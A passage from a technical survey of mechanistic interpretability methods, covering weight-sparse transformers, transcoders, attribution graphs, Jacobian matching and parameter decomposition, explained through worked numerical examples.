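5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then search for the number of nodes at which the task loss just reaches a target, normally 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. Dropping a node improves the pruning objective only if the task loss rises by less than the constant $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues retune settings such as $\lambda$ for every combination of model and task, which takes 256 pruning runs each time. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores before measuring the loss, because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled.

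Learned masks give much smaller circuits than ranking by gradients. They also give the search a lot of freedom, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found that some of the resulting circuits misdescribe the model.

### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary network, even a small set of neurons has a huge number of connections. Gao and colleagues avoid this by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they keep the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training. They compute gradients for all the weights, including the zeros, so a weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again.

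In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At each point where the model has nodes, all but the largest quarter of the activations are also set to zero. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept over many channels, which leaves less room for superposition. The model also has a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

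The models learn from synthetic Python code, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable was created as a set, or `+=` if it was created as a string. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text.

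Drori trained similar models on simple English stories and largely reproduced this result. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, because it has more possible connections to choose from and fewer actual connections per neuron. But Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense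 models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, but they hope to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look there for patterns that larger models share.

### Closing a quotation

The simplest circuit in the paper decides how to close a Python string. The input contains an opening token, either `("` or `('`, and the model must produce the matching `")` or `')`. The circuit does this almost perfectly with twelve nodes and nine edges, which is small enough for a reader to follow the whole calculation.

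The opening token's embedding sets the values of residual-stream channels 205 and 207. In the first MLP, neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and detects single quotes, while neuron 863 reads channel 207 and detects double quotes. Both neurons push channel 985 in the same direction, so it is positive after either kind of quote and indicates only that a string has opened. They also write to channel 460, but in opposite directions, so it is positive after a double quote and negative after a single quote. This part of the circuit uses six edges, two into the neurons and four out of them.

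The other three edges belong to an attention head in layer 10, which carries the information to the end of the string. One entry of the head's key vector reads channel 985, and one entry of its value vector reads channel 460. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, where the key is large. It copies the value from there to channel 83, which determines which closing quote the model predicts.

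Gao and colleagues tested the claim about the query by holding the query constant on all their training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for a zero ablation in the same head. Outside the task, channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, although they chose it as an unusually clean example. The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges in total, so the circuit leaves most of their connections unexplained.

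A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If each open bracket contributes a signal of 1, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. If the model works this way, it should close long nested lists with `]` when they need `]]`. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should also make it close a flat list with `]]`.

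Both errors occur in the full, unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability were vulnerable too. I normally expect a pruned circuit to do well on the inputs used to find it, so these predictions are more convincing evidence than high output agreement.

The three circuits the paper describes in detail are probably not typical. Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed leftover nodes by hand. Across their scaling comparison, the average circuit has hundreds to thousands of edges. They only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

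### How far the authors' own checks go

The pruning algorithm searches for circuits that preserve task performance on their own, so the circuits it finds do this more or less by construction. Gao and colleagues therefore also deleted each circuit and kept the rest of the model, and task performance collapsed.

They acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that replaces activations with values from other inputs. If an explanation treats two activation values as having the same meaning, swapping them should make no difference. This holds for some of their tasks but not others. If an explanation calls a node irrelevant, replacing its value with the value from any other training input should not affect performance. In early experiments, this was much harder to achieve than preserving performance when the node was replaced with its average.

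Gao and colleagues argue that replacing nodes with their averages is a good enough way to test a circuit. Replacing many nodes at once can put the network into a state it never normally reaches, but they expect such states to hurt performance much more often than they help, so the test should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. This seems right for a circuit chosen in advance, but it is less reassuring for one found by optimization, because the search will select whichever unusual states improve performance.

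### Single weights on all of the training text

A task circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, look for descriptions that hold over the whole training distribution. They set one MLP weight to zero, record how much the model's prediction changes at each token, and show the most affected passages to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. One successful guess was that the weight matters when the current token is `import` or `from`.

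They score a guess by restoring the zeroed weight only on tokens where the guess is true, and then only on tokens where it is false. Suppose zeroing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the guess is true reduces that increase to 0.0001, this recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it where the guess is false reduces the increase to 0.0008, this recovers 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best guess scores at least 0.75 and is true of no more than half of all tokens. A guess that selected tokens at random would score at most about 0.5.

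The stricter version of the test uses ten separate samples of new text and requires the average score to be reliably high:

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Nonzero weights that pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, children's stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

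The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is the best evidence that sparsity itself helps. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still fail, including about three quarters of those with a large effect on the loss. The pass rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the guesses, although the order of the four models stays the same.

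Some of the failures may come from the limited form of the guesses. One weight in the quote-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. It scored −0.98 when the guesses could refer only to the current token, because a quote mark alone is not enough to tell whether it opens or closes a string. When the guesses could also refer to tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83. The two weights from channels 205 and 207 to the quote-detecting neurons scored 0.98 and 0.99.

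The method shows when a weight matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim distinguish from what the weight computes. It also removes only one weight at a time, so it can underestimate the importance of weights that compensate for each other.

### Sparse activations with dense weights

Korznikov and colleagues instead built a small story model with dense weights in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at any token. This makes the neurons much easier to describe. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of a neuron and used it to predict where the neuron would be active, it was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss.

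Besides the circuit for "eat", Korznikov and colleagues searched for circuits on 15 other prompts. Fourteen of them reached an $F$ of at least 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median circuit needed 12. The exception was a sentence about wrapping a gift in colorful shiny "paper". Completeness was harder to achieve, as only 11 of the 16 circuits, including the one for "eat", brought $C$ down to 0.2 or less with 20 neurons. Each circuit covers a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues use the same circuit for all prompts in a task, so it is less clear what we can predict about other sentences from these circuits.

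Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to study what happens when a network has to fit many specialised neurons into fewer. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. If neurons in ordinary language models are similar, a few hundred could control subject-verb agreement in Llama without any of them having a single clear meaning.

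### From a sparse model to a dense one

A circuit in a model trained to be sparse explains that model, but not a dense model that performs the same task. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. Both predict poorly on largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. But similar outputs don't show that the dense model uses the same mechanism as the sparse circuit.

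To connect the two, they train a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each attention and MLP block, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's activations $h_i^{d}$ into sparse ones, and a decoder $g_i$ translates the sparse model's activations $h_i^{s}$ back. Besides predicting text and keeping translation errors small, the sparse model has to work as part of a hybrid. Let $y^{d}$ be the dense model's output, and let $S_i$ and $D_i$ stand for the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models from point $i$ onward. Training reduces

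$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\, S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\, D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big).$$

A run that starts in one model and finishes in the other should give the same answer as the dense model. Each hybrid run switches models only once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

The bridges translate a change to one node in the sparse model into a change in the dense model's activations. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a double-quoted string, then applied the translated change that would switch the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second experiment, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, which made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was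 weaker.

These results show that a direction in the dense model's activations affects the choice of closing quote, but not that the model computes this direction with two neurons or that a single head carries it to the end of the string. To explain the dense model, one would have to find a counterpart for each node in the sparse circuit and show that changing one counterpart affects the next as the circuit predicts. One would also have to show that the rest of the dense model makes little difference to the task. Gao and colleagues describe their bridge experiments as preliminary, and each of the two they report changes only one node.

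## Sparse circuits through substitute layers

Gao and colleagues got small circuits by training a new, sparse network, which leaves existing networks mostly unexplained. Transcoders are a way to get sparse parts from an existing network. A transcoder is a wide layer that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input while keeping most of its units, called latents, inactive. Researchers can then trace the computation through a few active latents instead of thousands of neurons. But they are studying a substitute, which may not work the way the original layer does.

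### Replacing an MLP

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the standard design. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, the transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each latent has a read vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines its activation $z_i$, and a write vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to $z_i$. This is the same layout as an ordinary MLP, but with many more units. Training minimizes

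$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The second term makes the latents sparse. With the other latents held fixed, a latent with an activation of 2 lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $2\lambda$.

A sparse autoencoder has the same architecture, but it learns to reproduce its own input, so it doesn't replace any computation. To explain how a direction before an MLP affects a direction after it, one still has to go through all the neurons in between, and the answer depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one sentence. We can't tell from that sentence whether English surnames would activate the later latent too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

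With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to a latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the write vector of $i$ and $e_j$ is the read vector of $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5 and $z_i = 4$, latent $i$ adds 2 to the sum that $j$ receives before its ReLU. (This leaves out the rescaling by the normalisation step.) Contributions from other tokens also pass through an attention head, which multiplies them by $W_O W_V$ and by the head's attention weight.

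To test how informative these connections are, the researchers tried to work out, without looking at any text, what some GPT-2 Small latents respond to. One latent received strong contributions from earlier latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the examples that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

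The evidence on whether transcoders are better than sparse autoencoders is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as accurate for a given sparsity in three models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a contrary result from the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of such tools. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, transcoders did strictly worse than autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two on their sparsely active story model, using its neurons as the known right answer. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its write vectors were closer to those of the true neurons. This test was close to a best case for transcoders because the layer already had the sparse form that a transcoder assumes.

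### Latents that write to several layers

If each MLP gets its own transcoder, the same feature often turns up in one layer after another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next, when a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They avoid such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ stands for the activations of the latents that read at layer $k$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

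$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty of $\lambda \tanh(c\,\|w_i\|\,a_i)$ on each latent, where $w_i$ is all the latent's write vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many latents are active than on how active they are.

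The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active at a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. One for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7 percent. Paths from the input tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter paths can hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer version shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version does not.

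### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Substituting the transcoder's output for every MLP's output gives a replacement model. On passages where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, the best replacement model had the same top prediction about half the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later latents, so the errors compound.

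A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for each prompt they study, with three corrections. As in RelP, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. They also add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's as a constant. If an MLP outputs $(3, 1)$ and the transcoder gives $(2.6, 1.2)$, they add $(0.4, -0.2)$.

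The local model's activations and output now match the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is any good. A transcoder with random weights would also match, almost entirely because of the corrections.

The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the active latents at each token position, the input tokens, the possible output tokens and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. An edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

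$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from the write vectors of $s$ to the read vector of $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Everything between two latents is linear once attention and normalisation are frozen, so the edges into a latent add up to exactly the number it receives before its threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

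These graphs can have millions of edges, and the next step is to prune them. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

For example, suppose a latent supplies 10 percent of an output's input directly and 50 percent of the input to a second latent, which in turn supplies 40 percent of the output's input. The first latent's total influence on the output is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of the influence left after the nodes are pruned. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.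 The researchers then group similar latents by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main routes. On one, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. On the other, latents for the rough sizes of the two numbers promote answers near 92, and the two routes together give 95.

Because attention is frozen, a graph cannot explain why a head attends where it does, which is sometimes the main part of the computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because the earlier name also followed "Aunt". In July 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published a method on the Transformer Circuits Thread for explaining attention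 patterns through interactions between features. Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost every node on those tokens was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

### Testing the graphs by perturbation

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers had to check it against the original model. In the addition example, they set the "ends in 6" latents to the negative of their usual values, and the model answered 98 with high confidence, as expected if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, negating the "ends in 9" latents should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

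They also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. They also applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the layers better.

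The perturbation tests are easier to pass than they might seem. Because attention is frozen in both models, the direct route between two latents is practically the same linear map in each, so an experiment on a direct edge is almost certain to confirm it. Only indirect effects, where one latent changes a second and the second changes a third, really test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero did too little. *Circuit Tracing* describes this validation as "very coarse". The validation supports the main routes in a graph better than it supports individual edges.

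### A latent for an input the layer doesn't treat specially

Language models are too complicated for anyone to know the right answer in advance, so Olah built a case where the original mechanism is known exactly. The layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using a pair of ReLUs per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the right ReLU pairs. Olah then made a fixed fraction of the inputs identical to

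$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots).$$

The layer does nothing special with $p$, but the transcoder learned a new latent for it, of the form

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(k\, p \cdot x - b).$$

Suppose $k = 1$ and $b = 2$. When $x = p$, the dot product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the latent has an activation of 1 and writes $p$, the correct output. If only one of the first three coordinates is nonzero, the dot product is at most 1 and the latent stays off.

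The latents for the first three coordinates also have to stay off when the input is $p$, or the output would be double what it should be. In Olah's transcoder, their read vectors had rotated to do this. For example, the first latent could read $x_1 - x_2 - x_3$ instead of $x_1$. That gives −1 on $p$, which the ReLU turns into zero, but it still gives $x_1$ when the other two coordinates are zero. This latent would wrongly output zero on $(0.5, 0.5, 0, \ldots)$, but such inputs are rare if most coordinates are usually zero.

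The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement because it uses one active latent on $p$ instead of the three in the faithful solution. If $p$ makes up 5 percent of the data, this saves an average of 0.1 active latents per input but causes some errors on rare inputs. Olah found that whether such a latent forms depends on the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty. At 5 percent repetition, forming the latent was only just worthwhile.

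A language model may well memorize some of the many repeated passages in real text, and a latent for a memorized passage would be faithful. But such a latent is not enough to show that the model memorized the passage, because the transcoder could have memorized it by itself.

### Comparing sensitivities

On $p$ itself, the layer and the transcoder give the same output. They differ in how they respond to small changes. If the first coordinate rises to 1.1, the layer outputs $(1.1, 1, 1)$ in the first three coordinates. In the example above, the transcoder outputs $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$, because its single active latent scales all three together. The Jacobian, the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each input coordinate, captures this difference. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

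$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer treats the coordinates independently, while in the transcoder each output depends on all three inputs. The Jacobian of any transcoder with ReLU latents is the sum of $d_i e_i^\top$ over the active latents, so it shows which read and write vectors are in use on a given input. Olah considers the Jacobian a natural way to compare mechanisms within one layer, because it stays the same under any reordering of the neurons or rescaling of their weights that preserves the computation.

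This suggests adding the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss, a remedy called Jacobian matching:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

The subscript $F$ means that one squares every entry of the difference and adds up the squares, which gives 6 in the example. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would be extremely expensive, so Olah uses an equivalent average over random vectors $v$,

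$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2,$$

where the constant $K$ depends on how $v$ is scaled. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, then $K = 1$. In the example, the squared length is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is again 6. With this term in the loss, the latent for $p$ disappeared, although the latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

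A transcoder can reduce this term by using latents that correct the sensitivities but leave the wrong mechanism in place. Suppose a latent has a read weight of 100, a write weight of 0.01, and a bias so negative that its activation is only 0.01. It changes the output by 0.0001 and adds very little to a penalty on total activation, but it changes one entry of the Jacobian by 1. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps significantly, because it is closer to a count of active latents, and suggests also penalizing each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

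Even when a transcoder isn't cheating, Olah doesn't want its Jacobian to match the layer's perfectly if the layer is in superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, activating it should give the layer's Jacobian one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that reproduced the small ones would be modelling interference. Nobody knows how large these effects are in a real layer, so it is hard to say how close the match should be.

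### How far the mechanisms can diverge

Olah's example concerns a single layer. For a whole network, Olah argues that matching every layer's output limits the divergence. This argument relies on each transcoder having only one nonlinear step in which it can differ from the layer it replaces.

That argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, since a latent in an early layer can write a later layer's output without passing through the steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network of two MLPs. The network takes four inputs and determines whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. The first MLP checks each pair, and a single neuron in the second MLP combines the results, so the network can't compute the answer without that neuron. A cross-layer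 transcoder reproduced both MLPs' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it did so by learning a lookup table from inputs to final answers, with eight latents in the first layer and none in the second.

The sparsity penalty is again part of the cause. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's write vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. Writing to an extra layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another latent there.

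There are signs of the same bias in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active latents across layers.

They also studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder graph had no such latents and made the completion look like pure memorization. The two sets of transcoders came from different groups, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. But the experiment on the invented licence is good evidence that the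 verb latents correspond to something the model uses.

### Parts with more than one direction

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's was only about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In the absolute-value example above, it would be 0.58 on the repeated input. Nearly all of the match in Gemma came from latents whose read and write vectors were close to those of a single neuron. Those latents alone also scored about 0.3, and the rest scored about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active of the MLP's own neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder.

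Some of the shortfall may be the interference that Olah would leave out, but the other latents still seem fairly arbitrary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million latents each from different random seeds, only about 22,000 latents had a close match in the other run. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately. The remaining latents can still help describe text, since many respond to specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picks out, but there is little evidence that the MLP computes with them.

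One limitation comes from the design itself. Each active latent adds a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, however many latents it has in total. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace latents with small matrices that switch on and off:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x.$$

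The function $\phi$ determines how active each part is. The matrices $U_t V_t$ had ranks between 32 and 512 in the best runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the 18-layer model, the new design's Jacobians matched the original MLP's substantially better than those of a transcoder with the same number of active parts. The transcoders' match also got worse as they grew, while the new design's was more stable.

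Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, goes further. It expands an MLP into tens of thousands of sublayers, only a few of which are active on any input, and each one applies a linear map of full rank. Storing that many separate matrices would be impossible, so the sublayers share most of their numbers. As Lindsey and colleagues explain, each column of $U_t$ is a shared vector $d_h$ multiplied entry by entry by a vector $c_t$ that belongs to the sublayer. In matrix form,

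$$U_t = \mathrm{diag}(c_t)\, D,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the shared vectors. Multiplying the rows of a matrix by nonzero numbers doesn't change its rank, so every $U_t$ can have the full rank of $D$. With 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a separate matrix would take about 2.4 million numbers, but each new $c_t$ takes only 768.

In language models with up to 3 billion weights, Oldfield and colleagues report that Mixture of Decoders achieves a significantly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. Its sublayers were about as specialised as transcoder latents in tests that used them to detect concepts and to steer the model. However, a full-rank sublayer is harder to interpret than a latent, which always writes in one direction. The sublayer's output can point in many directions depending on the input, so we learn little about what it does from knowing when it is active.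 Lindsey and colleagues had this difficulty even with their lower-rank parts. Some were clearly interpretable, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France" part that carried the influence of a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

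## Splitting the weights into rank-one parts

A transcoder imitates a layer with new weights, so it can learn a mechanism the layer doesn't have. Parameter decomposition instead writes the network's own weights as a sum of parts, then runs the original architecture with some of the parts removed. Infinitely many splits add up to the same weights, and the three main methods, which appeared between January 2025 and April 2026, differ mostly in how they choose one.

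### Whole parameter vectors

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD puts all of a network's weights into one vector $\theta$ and searches for parts $P_c$ that are vectors of the same length as $\theta$. Each part can therefore include weights from any mixture of neurons, heads and layers. If the network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, a single part could hold all of them. Removing that part should not change the network's output on inputs where it doesn't use the fact.

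Each training step of APD works as follows:

1. For each input, use the gradient of the output to estimate how much each part affects it.
2. Keep the $k$ parts with the largest estimates, add them up, and run the network with this sum in place of $\theta$.
3. Adjust the parts to reduce three losses: the difference between this run's output and the original output, the squared difference between $\sum_c P_c$ and $\theta$, and a penalty on the rank of the matrices inside the parts that were kept.

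In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the reduced network to match some of the original's hidden activations, because the parts might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they thought they knew the right answer. One was the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses five features into two dimensions and recovers them with a ReLU. APD found five parts, one per feature. They pointed in almost the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11 percent too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty on rank shrinks the parts, and that each part also contains a little of the others to reproduce the interference between features.

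### More parts than the rank

The first matrix in that toy model has two rows and five columns, so its rank is two, yet the sensible answer has five parts. Call the columns $w_1, \ldots, w_5$, and let $e_c$ be the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{5} w_c\, e_c^\top.$$

Part $c$ reads the $c$-th input and writes the direction that represents feature $c$. The five write vectors lie in one plane, so they can't all be perpendicular to one another. The sum doesn't require them to be, but a singular value decomposition does, so it has only two parts.

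The five-part split is better because it needs fewer parts on each input. If only feature 3 is active, the other four parts output zero, so removing them partly or fully doesn't change the result. The split into two singular parts needs both on nearly every input.

The same holds for the second matrix, $W^\top$, but because of the ReLU. In the pentagon example from the background section, the parts for the two neighbours of feature 3 each have the value 0.31, and the bias subtracts 0.31. If we multiply either part by a mask $r$ between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU is $0.31r - 0.31$. This is never positive, so the output is zero whatever $r$ is. For the two remaining features, the input is $-0.81r - 0.31$, so the output is also zero. All four parts therefore interact with the activation without affecting the output.

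Allowing extra parts makes the split even less determined, because many more sets of parts have the same sum. The methods rely on their other conditions to pick a good split.

### Rank-one parts and learned importances

APD is impractical for networks much larger than toy models. Each part is as big as the whole network, so splitting the roughly 28 million attention and MLP weights of the four-layer language model into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose $k$ without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses, and APD gave good answers only in a narrow range of settings. Its gradient estimates can also be badly wrong. Suppose a ReLU receives 3 from one part and −2 from the others, and so outputs 1. The estimated effect of removing the first part is 3, but removing it lowers the output only from 1 to 0.

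*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all of these problems. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts $u_c v_c^\top$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each part takes 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with 2.4 million for a full matrix. Mechanisms that span several matrices or need a higher rank have to be assembled from these parts afterwards.

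SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed $k$ with a learned quantity. The causal importance $g_c(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that predicts how far part $c$ must be kept on input $x$. An importance of 0 means that we should be able to remove any fraction of the part without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that the part has to stay whole. To train these predictions, SPD draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each part and sets the part's mask to

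$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c.$$

The mask therefore lies between $g_c$ and 1. For a part with importance 0.2, $r = 0$ gives a mask of 0.2, $r = 0.5$ gives 0.6 and $r = 1$ gives 1.

Suppose three parts add 4, 2 and −1 to one output, for a total of 5, and have importances of 1, 0.5 and 0. The first part's mask is always 1. If $r$ is 0.4 for the second part and 0.9 for the third, their masks are 0.7 and 0.9, and the output is

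$$4 + 0.7 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 1 = 4.5.$$

The error of 0.5 signals to the training procedure that at least one importance is too low. Each part needs its own random number because, if both parts shared a single $r$, the errors would cancel and the output would always be $4 + 2(0.5 + 0.5r) - r = 5$.

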